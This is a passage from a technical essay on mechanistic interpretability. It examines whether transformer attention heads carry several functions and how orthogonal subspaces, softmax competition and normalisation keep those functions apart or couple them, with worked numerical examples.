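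By this measure, 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The typical head gave 23% of its remaining attention to its main operation. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, all of them attending to nearby tokens. The number of nearly pure heads therefore depends on how the operations are categorized.

This makes it hard to treat the 1,005 diffuse heads as polysemantic. A head that gives each earlier token a little less weight than the one after it follows a single rule, but it spreads its attention over several of Oskin's operations. A head that always attends to the previous token could do different things with different tokens and still look pure. Detecting either case requires looking at what the head copies.

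Older work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how overlapping categories can inflate a count. For each role, *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) divided the average attention that a head gives to the tokens relevant to that role by the average it gives to all tokens. A head had the role if a statistical test over 1,000 inputs showed that this ratio was above 3. Each role was tested separately, so a head could have any number of roles, and one head had eight of the nine.

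However, these eight roles may amount to far fewer functions, partly because some of them mostly describe the same behaviour. Averaged over four tasks, 70.9% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as heads that attend to nearby words, because a verb's subject or object is often next to it. On average, 73% of heads had the role of attending to the special tokens that begin a text or separate sentences, but Pande and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that attending to the separator does nothing, much as GPT-2's heads attend to the first token when they are inactive.

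A newer example from machine translation is harder to interpret. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that help with several kinds of context-dependent translation and with different language pairs. It calls them "general-purpose" heads and suggests that their outputs share a component across tasks. If so, a head could help with several tasks while having only one broad function.

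These surveys support the claim that most heads in GPT-2 Small contribute to features that a person would regard as unrelated, but they do not establish a precise percentage, especially for language models in general.

### A head with one main function

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one function, stopping the model from repeating words too readily, accounts for most of what head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers the probability of that word, which leaves more probability for "war".

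The researchers checked this on OpenWebText, a collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model had been strongly predicting a word from the context, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

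The weights gave similar results across the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, the OV circuit puts it among the ten tokens it suppresses most. In the QK circuit, a query that predicts a token matches that same token best in 95.7% of cases. To test whether the head simply matches identical tokens, McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test with queries that represented a token's presence instead of its prediction. The matches were much weaker, which suggests that the head responds mainly to the model's predictions.

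They then measured how much of the head's effect this one function explains, by removing everything else that the head does. They restricted the head in two ways:

1. For each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that directly lowers that token's score.
2. They kept the output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.

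Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average change in the model's predictions under these restrictions, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average change when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its average. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

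In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the figure was 88.1%. This test is much stricter than checking ten features or finding that an ablation worsens performance, because the description has to stand in for the head on ordinary text.

The remaining 23.1% could come from other functions, or from forms of copy suppression that the restrictions removed by mistake. The first restriction alone preserved 81.1% of the effect, and the second alone preserved 95.2%. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes, and relatively little from which tokens it attends to. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

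L10H7 has one main function, but the study does not prove that it has no others, so the head could still be what Olah calls slightly polysemantic. The result is compatible with the survey of GPT-2 Small, which allows for a minority of heads with a single function. L10H7 was not chosen at random, so the result is only weak evidence about how many other heads the same analysis could explain.

### When a head passes the usual tests

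Several of these studies use ablation to show that a head performs a task, but other components can hide the effect. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name in the task about John and Mary. L10H7 and a similar head then had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the model's recovery. A head may therefore still have a role in a task even if ablating it has only a small effect.

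A large effect can mislead as well. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four kinds of evidence about a head's role:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Reversal:** restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
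- **Transfer:** moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's computation there.

Researchers often use the first three tests to assign a role to a head. Quirke asked whether heads that pass those tests also pass the fourth. He used three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. For each model and type of prompt, he searched for up to five heads whose removal hurt performance on that type much more than on the others.

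A head in the first layer of Qwen looked like a good candidate for adding times. Removing the set of five heads that it led lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of prompt. Restoring this head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that asked for a time to be added and inserted it into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, so the transfer appeared to work.

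But the answer's score rose even more, by 1.338, when the inserted output came from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The insertion had moved general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add. Six single heads and two sets of five heads passed the first three tests with most of their effect on the prompt, but none transferred cleanly. Restoring one Llama head's output repaired all the damage, but transferring that output changed the relevant score by only 0.001.

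These failed transfers in the large models do not prove that the heads lack the computations, because the failures could partly reflect the test's limits. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 items per type. Quirke also checked whether a related method could detect a known transferable state. In Qwen, adding such a state raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. A small model trained for the purpose gave a positive result despite an explicit competing instruction, but in only one of three training runs.

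A head with several functions might also fail this test because Quirke replaced the head's whole output, including anything else the head was carrying. If the instruction to add took up only part of the output, the rest could have caused the broad effects he saw. He did not systematically compare replacing the whole output with replacing only part of it, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether this happened or whether there was no transferable computation.

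The results limit what the earlier ablations can show. Ablating GPT-2's head 10.2 hurt both digit copying and link completion, but this does not show that the head contains a separate computation for each. The evidence for head 1.4 is somewhat stronger, because the researchers also saw it attend differently across the tasks. The description of copy suppression depends less on ablation, because the weights also support it.

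### Labels from a single task

A description of a head based on one task can easily be incomplete. Head 1.4 had two behaviours in the docstring task and at least one more on ordinary text. For some heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John and Mary task, none of the top ten features reflected the head's supposed role, possibly because these heads mainly do something else.

Studying a head on narrow tasks can also make a single function look like several, so that the head seems polysemantic. Researchers called heads like L10H7 "negative name movers" in the John and Mary task, because they made the correct name less likely, and "anti-induction heads" on repeated text. McDougall and colleagues later explained both behaviours as copy suppression. When other heads strongly predict a name or a repeated token from the context, L10H7 reduces that prediction, whether or not it is correct.

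Heads with the same label can differ too. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row, while 5.5 mostly works with one. When they edited real passages with a longer match so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. These more precise labels help predict when each head will act, but they do not give either head a second function.

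Sometimes the label describes a head's task at too high a level. Quirke found a head in Qwen that was important for arithmetic prompts, but further tests showed that removing it caused damage that was not specific to arithmetic. The head seemed to help produce the answer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. In a model with 14 million parameters, these heads behaved considerably differently when the researchers changed the word's position or part of speech, so they may be specialised for something simpler that happens to help. Heads in a model with 410 million parameters were less affected by these changes, which makes them more plausible candidates for disambiguation heads.

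Even there, the researchers measured the heads' contributions only on their original sentences with ambiguous words. They suggest comparing phrases such as "marinated lamb", where "lamb" could mean the animal or the meat, with "marinated pork", which has no such ambiguity. If a head behaves the same way in both, "disambiguation" describes one use of the head rather than the rule it follows.

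## How orthogonal subspaces could keep two functions apart

Researchers showed that head 1.4 had several behaviours, but not how its weights kept them apart. Each function may use its own share of the head's 64 dimensions. The line-width head, for example, links the two halves of years and also attends from one line break to the previous one. It might use different dimensions for each function, although nobody has shown that its weights work this way.

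Take the 64-dimensional space of queries and keys, and divide it into two orthogonal subspaces, one for years and one for line breaks. The query matrix sends the query features for years into the first subspace and those for line breaks into the second. The key matrix does the same with the key features. Every query and key is then a sum of two parts:

$$q_i = q_i^{\text{years}} + q_i^{\text{lines}}, \qquad k_j = k_j^{\text{years}} + k_j^{\text{lines}}$$

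Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i^{\text{years}} \cdot k_j^{\text{years}} + q_i^{\text{lines}} \cdot k_j^{\text{lines}} + q_i^{\text{years}} \cdot k_j^{\text{lines}} + q_i^{\text{lines}} \cdot k_j^{\text{years}}$$

The last two are cross-terms, in which one function's queries meet the other function's keys. Both are zero, because each multiplies vectors from orthogonal subspaces. The head's score is therefore the sum of the scores that two smaller heads would give. In terms of the QK circuit,

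$$W_{QK} = W_{QK}^{\text{years}} + W_{QK}^{\text{lines}}, \qquad \text{rank}\, W_{QK}^{\text{years}} + \text{rank}\, W_{QK}^{\text{lines}} \le 64$$

The OV circuit can split in the same way:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left( W_{OV}^{\text{years}} x_j + W_{OV}^{\text{lines}} x_j \right)$$

The values have 64 dimensions separate from those of the queries and keys, so a function can use a few dimensions in the query-key circuit and many in the value-output circuit, or the reverse. If two functions write to orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, a later component can read one function's output without the other's. But both functions use the same attention weights, so separating their values does not give each its own attention pattern.

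The years part does nothing on text without years. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the general mechanism, in which weights that read from a subspace orthogonal to the current activations map them to zero and so have no effect on that input.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each function needs only one dimension, so we can ignore the other 62. The query at "776" is (8, 0), and the key at "1" is also (8, 0). The query and key at a line break are both (0, 8). Every other token has a key of (0, 0).

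When "776" is the current token, its dot product with the key at "1" is 64. Dividing by the square root of the head dimension, which is 8, gives a score of 8. Line breaks score 0, because (8, 0) · (0, 8) = 0, and so does everything else. If there are 99 positions besides the matching one, the matching position gets

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.97$$

of the attention. Each of the others gets about 0.0003, whether or not it is a line break. When the current token is a line break, the same calculation applies to an earlier line break, and "1" scores 0.

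The zero cross-term limits how much attention line breaks draw away from "1". Suppose the keys at line breaks kept their length but stood at 60 degrees to the year query instead of 90. Each line break would then score 4. If ten of the 99 other positions were line breaks, they would together receive about 15% of the attention, and the share for "1" would fall to 82%.

Only one query feature is active at a time in this example. If both were active, their matches would compete in the same softmax, even if the cross-terms were zero.

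### Why every head can be split

Any head's QK circuit can be split into orthogonal parts, so such a split is not in itself evidence that the head has two functions. For example, putting the first 32 terms of the circuit's singular value decomposition in one part and the rest in another gives two orthogonal parts with no cross-terms, even in a head that only does induction. The split can explain how two functions stay separate only if the features for one function fall into one part and the features for the other function fall into the other part.

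*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect some alignment of this kind. It considers a head that has to match a set of orthogonal query-side vectors with a set of orthogonal key-side vectors. The simplest matrix that gives matched pairs high scores and all other pairs zero has exactly those vectors as its singular vectors. The paper therefore predicts that when a head tests for a pair of low-dimensional subspaces, training will produce groups of singular vectors that match them.

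However, the decomposition can mix functions that have the same strength. In the worked example, both matches have a strength of 8, so rotating the directions for years and line breaks by any angle within their plane gives equally valid singular vectors. We could not tell from the weights alone which pair of directions corresponds to the functions.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn a split without cross-terms from the behaviour of real heads. They trained query features and key features in pairs, and let each query feature interact only with its partner. The sum of these interactions had to reproduce the head's attention pattern. With one-dimensional features, they struggled to match the patterns closely while keeping the number of active features far below the head dimension. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced pattern, and adding more features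 did not help. They suspected that one-dimensional pairs might be too limited and moved on to pairs with more dimensions. This was early work, and they could not rule out a problem with the training setup.

They had also considered how finely to divide a head. In an earlier attempt, they trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate a layer of a real model, and penalised each simple head by

$$\left[ N(W_{QK})\, N(W_{OV}) \right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

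where $N$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths $\sigma_n$ in the singular value decomposition. Two invented cases with $\beta = 0.75$ show how this penalty treats different behaviours:

- **Two unrelated skip-trigrams**, each with a strength of 1 in both circuits, cost $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ in one head, but only $1 + 1 = 2$ in two heads. The penalty favours splitting them.
- **Induction** with ten matching dimensions and ten copying dimensions, all of strength 1, costs $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$ in one head. Dividing it into ten heads by the token they match would cost $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56$, because each head would still need all ten copying dimensions. The penalty favours keeping it whole.

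This agrees with the earlier definition of a function, under which induction is one rule no matter how many tokens it covers. The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought poorly optimised training was the most likely cause, and they moved on to simpler experiments.

### Three grades of separation

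The worked example uses orthogonal subspaces, the strictest form of separation. A vector's dot product with a direction in one subspace is therefore unaffected by the vector's component in the other.

Subspaces that are only linearly independent, like the floor and the leaning pole, still allow exact separation, but the reader has to correct for the lean. Suppose a head writes an amount $a$ along a direction $u$ and an amount $b$ along a direction $v$, where both directions have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$. A later component that takes the dot product with $u$ gets $a + b\cos\theta$, which includes interference from $b$. To recover $a$ alone, it can read along

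$$w = \frac{u - v\cos\theta}{\sin^2\theta}$$

This vector is orthogonal to $v$, and its dot product with $u$ is 1. But its length is $1/\sin\theta$, so it amplifies noise from the rest of the residual stream by that factor. The factor is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and about 5.8 at 10 degrees. For larger subspaces, the first principal angle between them determines the worst case.

The dimensions of the subspaces can add up to at most 64 whether the subspaces are orthogonal or only linearly independent, so linear independence does not allow more functions than orthogonality does.

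If there are more functions than dimensions, no linear reader can always recover every function's contribution. For example, three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, add up to zero, so the result is the same when all three are equally active as when none are. Having more functions than dimensions can work only when few functions are active at once, and it helps that a space with many dimensions has room for many nearly orthogonal directions.

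*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* suggests that a head could recognise more subspaces than its rank by using a small combination of singular vectors for each concept and reusing the same vectors in different combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* allows for the same possibility, since it divides a weight matrix into rank-1 parts that can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns.

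### Orthogonality inside a head depends on the basis

As Wang's point about internal bookkeeping implies, rotating a head's queries and keys together changes nothing the model computes. A rotation preserves angles, so it would also leave orthogonal subspaces orthogonal. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a much larger family of changes that also leave the model's behaviour alone. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$, and every key by the transpose of its inverse, written $\Lambda^{-\top}$. Then

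$$(\Lambda q_i) \cdot (\Lambda^{-\top} k_j) = q_i^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} k_j = q_i \cdot k_j$$

so every score stays the same. The angles between queries generally do not. To see this in the worked example, shorten all the vectors to length 1 and take

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Query before | Query after | Key before | Key after |
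|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Line breaks | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two queries, which were at right angles, are now 45 degrees apart, and the two keys are 135 degrees apart. Yet each query still has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with the other key (the cross-term).

Changing the basis with $\Lambda$ can therefore change whether two functions' queries are orthogonal, but it does not change what the head computes, including whether the cross-terms vanish. If two functions' query subspaces are linearly independent, some choice of $\Lambda$ will make them orthogonal, so the first two grades of separation are equivalent inside the head. They still differ in the residual stream, because $\Lambda$ does not change what the head reads from or writes to it.

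A head's value vectors can also be transformed without changing what the layer computes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes which changes to the weights preserve an attention layer's function. In the basic design, each head allows one invertible matrix for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs, and the heads can be reordered. Apart from rare special cases, no other changes preserve the function. Because these matrices need not preserve angles, a researcher who found orthogonal value subspaces would still need to check whether the outputs were orthogonal in the residual stream.

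This affects some of the measurements described earlier. Luger and colleagues compared two features by the cosine of the angle between their keys, and both that result and the exact shape of their PCA plots depended on the basis. But if two features have identical keys in one basis, they have identical keys in every basis. Yao and colleagues discuss a practical case, KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that behave identically without it.

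Comparing queries with keys is safer, because changing the basis leaves a zero dot product between them at zero and a negative one negative. Luger and colleagues made this comparison for the head that attends between places and things that do not belong with them. After subtracting the average query and the average key, they found that the cosine between a country's query and a city's key averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. A different basis could change the size of the −0.47 but not its sign. The result shows that a trained head can keep many query–key pairs from interacting much, though here all the pairs belong to one mechanism rather than two functions.

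Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model's angles are real properties of that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But they want to see the same angles in several training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

Training might produce such consistency. Many training procedures include weight decay, which favours weights with a small sum of squares. Jermyn and colleagues point out that minimising the sum of squares of two factor matrices has the same effect as minimising the nuclear norm of their product. Among all equivalent versions of a full-rank head's queries and keys, those with the smallest sum of squares differ only by a rotation, which preserves angles. If weight decay brought a head close to this minimum, its angles would not be arbitrary, but they would still depend on the training procedure as well as on the function the model computes.

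### What rotary position encoding changes

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream before the first layer, so the basis within each head can still be changed freely. Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead. In a head with 64 dimensions, this encoding groups the dimensions into 32 planes and rotates the queries and keys within each plane by an angle that depends on their position. The angle changes with position at a different rate in each plane. The score therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content.

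An arbitrary $\Lambda$ no longer cancels out, because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional cases, the remaining freedom for queries and keys is a rotation and a scaling within each plane. That leaves 64 adjustable numbers per head instead of 4,096. The freedom for values and outputs stays the same.

Angles can still change, because the planes can scale by different amounts. For example, the queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are orthogonal. Doubling the last two coordinates, which form the second plane, gives (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, −2, 0), whose dot product is −3. But two functions stay orthogonal under every permitted change if one uses only the first plane and the other uses only the second.

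Separate planes also keep cross-terms at zero over every distance. Suppose one function's query is (1, 0) and another's key is (0, 1) in the same plane. Their dot product is zero when the two tokens are at the same position, but a quarter turn of one vector relative to the other puts them in line. Because the planes rotate at different speeds, interference in one cannot cancel interference in another at all distances. Two functions therefore have no cross-terms at any distance only if no plane contains both a query component from one and a key component from the other. Functions that share a slowly rotating plane can still be well separated over short distances.

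In some models, several query heads share one set of keys, which further restricts the change of basis. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rescaling the shared keys then requires the inverse rescaling in every query head that uses them. One head's basis therefore cannot change independently of the others'.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

A head can have several functions without superposition if their outputs lie in orthogonal subspaces. A later component can then distinguish the functions using only that head's output. A neuron has a single output direction, so distinguishing its functions requires the outputs of other neurons too. Luger and colleagues conclude that some polysemantic heads involve superposition and others do not. They have not determined which kind the line-width head is.

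A later component reads the residual stream, which contains the outputs of many heads and MLPs. These outputs may overlap even if one head writes its own outputs to orthogonal subspaces. The argument therefore shows only that a head can have several functions without using superposition internally.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, has listed three other ways a component can be polysemantic without superposition. He was writing mainly about neurons.

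In the first, the features are orthogonal but do not line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but a simple change of basis recovers each feature exactly. Chan also gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A neuron that helps compute $(x+y)^2$ responds when either $x$ or $y$ is large. It looks polysemantic to someone who tests $x$ and $y$ separately, even though the problem has only two dimensions. A head whose functions lie in orthogonal subspaces is similar, because its functions also don't match one-to-one with the units that researchers examine.

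The second possibility is that the model represents some features nonlinearly. Chan's examples include transformers with one attention layer, whose softmax lets one token suppress the effect of another, which a simple sum of skip-trigrams cannot describe. The third is that the model uses something like a dense binary code, where individual directions have no meaning and only the whole combination of values does. Chan considers the extreme versions of this too artificial for ordinary training to produce.

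Chan's first case conflicts with the claim by Luger and colleagues that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition. They count it as superposition whenever a neuron's output is ambiguous without the outputs of other neurons. Chan uses the term only for representing more features than there are dimensions, which matches the definition given earlier. By that definition, the two-neuron layer has polysemantic neurons but no superposition. This disagreement is about neurons and does not affect the argument that a head can avoid superposition. Chan had no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thought superposition probably explained much of the observed polysemanticity.

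### How many functions fit in 64 dimensions

If each function needs $r$ dimensions in the QK circuit, a 64-dimensional head can hold at most $64/r$ functions, rounded down, without cross-terms. If rotary position encoding applies to all 64 dimensions, keeping the functions separate at every token distance requires giving each one whole two-dimensional rotation planes, so a function that needs one dimension takes up two.

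| Dimensions per function | Most functions, no rotary encoding | Most functions, separate at every distance with rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 21 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |

The OV circuit has a separate limit of 64 dimensions, and a head's functions must fit in both circuits. Ten functions that each need 3 dimensions for matching fit easily in the QK circuit, but if each also copies 10 dimensions of its own, only six fit in the OV circuit. Functions that copy the same kind of information can share value dimensions, but then the output can't be used to tell which function produced it. A head that attends to the first token when none of its functions apply may need another QK dimension to do so.

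Researchers know little about how many dimensions real functions need. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied heads in Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, that attend to the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. After accounting for the average query and key, it reduced these heads' QK circuits to 3 dimensions without loss. A head with 64 dimensions would have room for 21 functions of that size. But the reduction applies to a single task, and the features it captured were partly specific to the letters A to D. The heads could use other dimensions on other text.

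Luger and colleagues speculate that most attention behaviours might fit in 2 to 6 dimensions, which would allow 10 to 32 behaviours per head. They also think some may need nearly the whole head. If an induction function took 60 dimensions, its head would have room for only four skip-trigrams.

Several small functions can share one head and use more of its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a whole head is larger than needed for a job that moves little information, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. A head that did only this would leave most of its dimensions unused.

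The budget does not determine how a trained model assigns functions to heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent processes. The models tracked the processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but this did not force them to give each process its own head, because the task fixed only the combined contribution of all the heads. A head could specialise in one process, work on one with other heads, or contribute to several at once. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

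## What orthogonal subspaces cannot separate

Orthogonal subspaces remove the cross-terms from a head's scores, but the head still turns all the scores into a single set of weights and uses those weights to copy a single mixture of values. Two functions can therefore interfere with each other even when every cross-term is zero.

### Competition in the softmax

In the invented example of years and line breaks, only one query feature was active at a time. Now suppose both are active at one position, so that the query is (8, 8). No real token is both a line break and the end of a year, but other pairs of functions can overlap like this. The text contains one "1" with a key of (8, 0), one line break with a key of (0, 8), and 98 unrelated positions with keys of (0, 0). Both matches score 8, and each gets

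$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^8 + 98} \approx \frac{2981}{6060} \approx 0.49$$

of the attention. Either match would have had 0.97 if its function had been the only one active. If the key at the line break is (0, 10) instead, its score rises from 8 to 10, and the share for "1" falls to

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^{10} + 98} \approx \frac{2981}{25105} \approx 0.12$$

The years function still has the same query, key and score. A later component that reads only the years part of the output gets an uncontaminated signal in the right direction, but at about an eighth of its usual strength.

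Sharing a softmax can also change which position gets the most attention, because a position's scores for the two functions add up before the head exponentiates them. Suppose one position partly matches both functions and scores 5 on each, while two other positions each fully match only one function and score 8 on it. If each function had its own head, the full match in each head would get about 20 times as much attention as the partial match. In a shared head, the partial match scores 10 and gets about 7 times as much attention as either full match.

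Competition between keys could also be useful. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A's keys higher. With scores of 12 for A and 8 for B, A gets 98% of the attention when both are present, and B gets 97% when A is absent. They leave open how often heads do this. Their analysis looked at one query and one key at a time, so it could not reveal logic that depends on competition. A full description of a head that works this way would have to include the order of priority as well as the two rules.

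### One attention pattern for everything the head copies

Even with separate value dimensions, both functions share one set of attention weights. If the years function causes the head to attend to a position, the line-break part of the OV circuit still copies anything it can read there. The real line-width head relies on character counts from heads in the previous layer. If "1" also carried a count that the OV circuit could read, the head would copy it to "776" along with the information about the year. This unwanted copying disappears only if the positions that one function selects lack the features that the other function copies.

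The skip-trigram bugs that Elhage and colleagues found are a case in which the leak is unavoidable. Write $a$ for the earlier token, $b$ for the current token and $c$ for a possible next token. They describe the effect of a single head on the score for $c$ as roughly a product of two factors:

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit, and neither contains both $b$ and $c$. With "keep" as the earlier token, there are four combinations:

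| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | $f_1(\text{in})\, f_2(\text{mind})$, correct | $f_1(\text{in})\, f_2(\text{bay})$, wrong |
| "at" | $f_1(\text{at})\, f_2(\text{mind})$, wrong | $f_1(\text{at})\, f_2(\text{bay})$, correct |

The product of the two correct entries equals the product of the two wrong ones, because both products contain the same four factors. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a head that raises both correct phrases must also raise both wrong ones. The head can only shift the error from one wrong phrase to the other. Suppose "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.8 and "at" attends to it with weight 0.2, and the OV circuit raises "mind" by 1.25 and "bay" by 5 per unit of attention. Each correct phrase then gains 1 point, while the wrong phrases "keep … at mind" and "keep … in bay" gain 0.25 and 4 points.

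If "mind" and "bay" were stored in orthogonal directions, a later component could distinguish them, but the head would still write both whenever it attended to "keep".

Elhage and colleagues think the arrangement probably helps the model on balance, though they did not measure how much harm the bugs do. They expect other components to hide part of the problem in larger models. An MLP could use "in" to favour "mind" over "bay", because the residual stream at the current position contains both the head's output and the current token. Even in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the direct path from the current token to the prediction can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

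### A common scale factor from normalisation

The equations for a head left out the rescaling of each residual-stream vector before the head reads it. In RMSNorm, a common version, the model divides the vector by its length and then multiplies by learned constants. We can fold the constants into the head's matrices, but not the division, because the length differs from token to token. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) shows that this division makes otherwise independent subspaces depend on each other.

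Information with no component in the years subspace can still weaken the years function, because normalization divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the years part of a vector has length 12 and the orthogonal remainder has length 9. The whole vector has length 15, so after the division the years part has length 12/15, or 0.8. If the remainder grows to 16, the whole vector has length 20 and the years part ends up with length 0.6. The years query is then a quarter shorter, so with the same keys, a score of 8 drops to 6. In a text with 99 other positions that each score 0, the matching token's share of the attention drops from 0.97 to 0.80.

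Menary and colleagues define a semantic subspace as an independent part of the representation that can fully determine a head's attention scores. Without normalisation, one head can depend only on subspace $A$ while a parallel head depends only on subspace $B$, as long as the subspaces are linearly independent. With normalisation before the head, their theorem requires orthogonal spheres, meaning that the part of the vector in each subspace has a fixed length and the two parts are always at right angles.

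The proof examines the squared length of the vector. Ignoring everything outside the two subspaces, this is

$$|x|^2 = |x_A|^2 + |x_B|^2 + 2\, x_A \cdot x_B$$

The first head's scores must stay the same when only the content of $B$ changes, so the total length cannot depend on that content. The same holds for the second head and $A$. Menary and colleagues conclude that each of the three terms must be constant. They also argue that $x_A \cdot x_B$ must be zero, because any other constant would let the content of one subspace restrict the content of the other.

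The theorem is about separate heads, but the same argument applies to two functions in one head, because both take the same normalised vector as input. Moving one function to another head in the same layer would therefore not remove this kind of coupling.

A fixed length is a strict condition, because it limits a one-dimensional subspace to two values, a fixed amount and its negative. A feature that is present in some tokens and absent in others breaks the condition, since its length is zero when it is absent. Exact independence therefore seems unlikely in a language model, and how much the total length varies in practice matters more.

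Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846) and measured the lengths of the vectors each head attended to, weighting them by attention and leaving out the start token. In the main model, 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the median. In two variants, the range was roughly 30%. This fits the theory, but similar total lengths do not show that the model keeps information in orthogonal spheres.

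Menary and colleagues also tested how sensitive the main model was to random noise in the lengths of its queries, keys and values. Noise of 1% in every layer reduced the accuracy per token by about 10% or more. Most of this damage came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens. Heads with at least 95% of their attention on one token were stable, although the spread-out heads may have mattered more to the task. With stronger noise, the concentrated heads sometimes switched to a different token, which the researchers call circuit collapse. This happened in 1% of cases at a noise level of 11% in the main model, and at 7.5% and 5.5% in the two variants.

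The theory explains why a switch takes so much noise. Changing the length of a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Changing the lengths of keys can reverse the order of two scores only when they are close. For example, scores of 8 and 7.5 become 7.68 and 7.80 if the first key shrinks by 4% and the second grows by 4%. But a key at right angles to the query scores 0 at any length. Orthogonality therefore helps keep the same token chosen, even though the amount of attention it gets can change.

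The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues say they did not directly observe independent subspaces or interference between them. The experiment shows how such interference could affect a small model, but not how much of it occurs.

They also tried normalising each head's queries, keys and values after its matrices had produced them. In theory, separate heads then need only linearly independent subspaces rather than orthogonal ones. This version did about as well on familiar kinds of sums (91.0% accuracy against 91.4%) but much worse on longer ones (46.8% against 66.7%). Normalisation would also couple two functions inside one head in a new way, because it rescales the head's whole query. For example, the query (8, 8) has length 11.3, and shrinking it to length 8 gives (5.7, 5.7). Both scores would fall from 8 to 5.7 because both functions were active.

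### Functions needed in different contexts

Two functions don't compete in the softmax if they never apply at the same position. The line-width head seems to avoid competition this way, because its three behaviours start from different kinds of token. Each behaviour can use nearly all of the head's attention where it applies.

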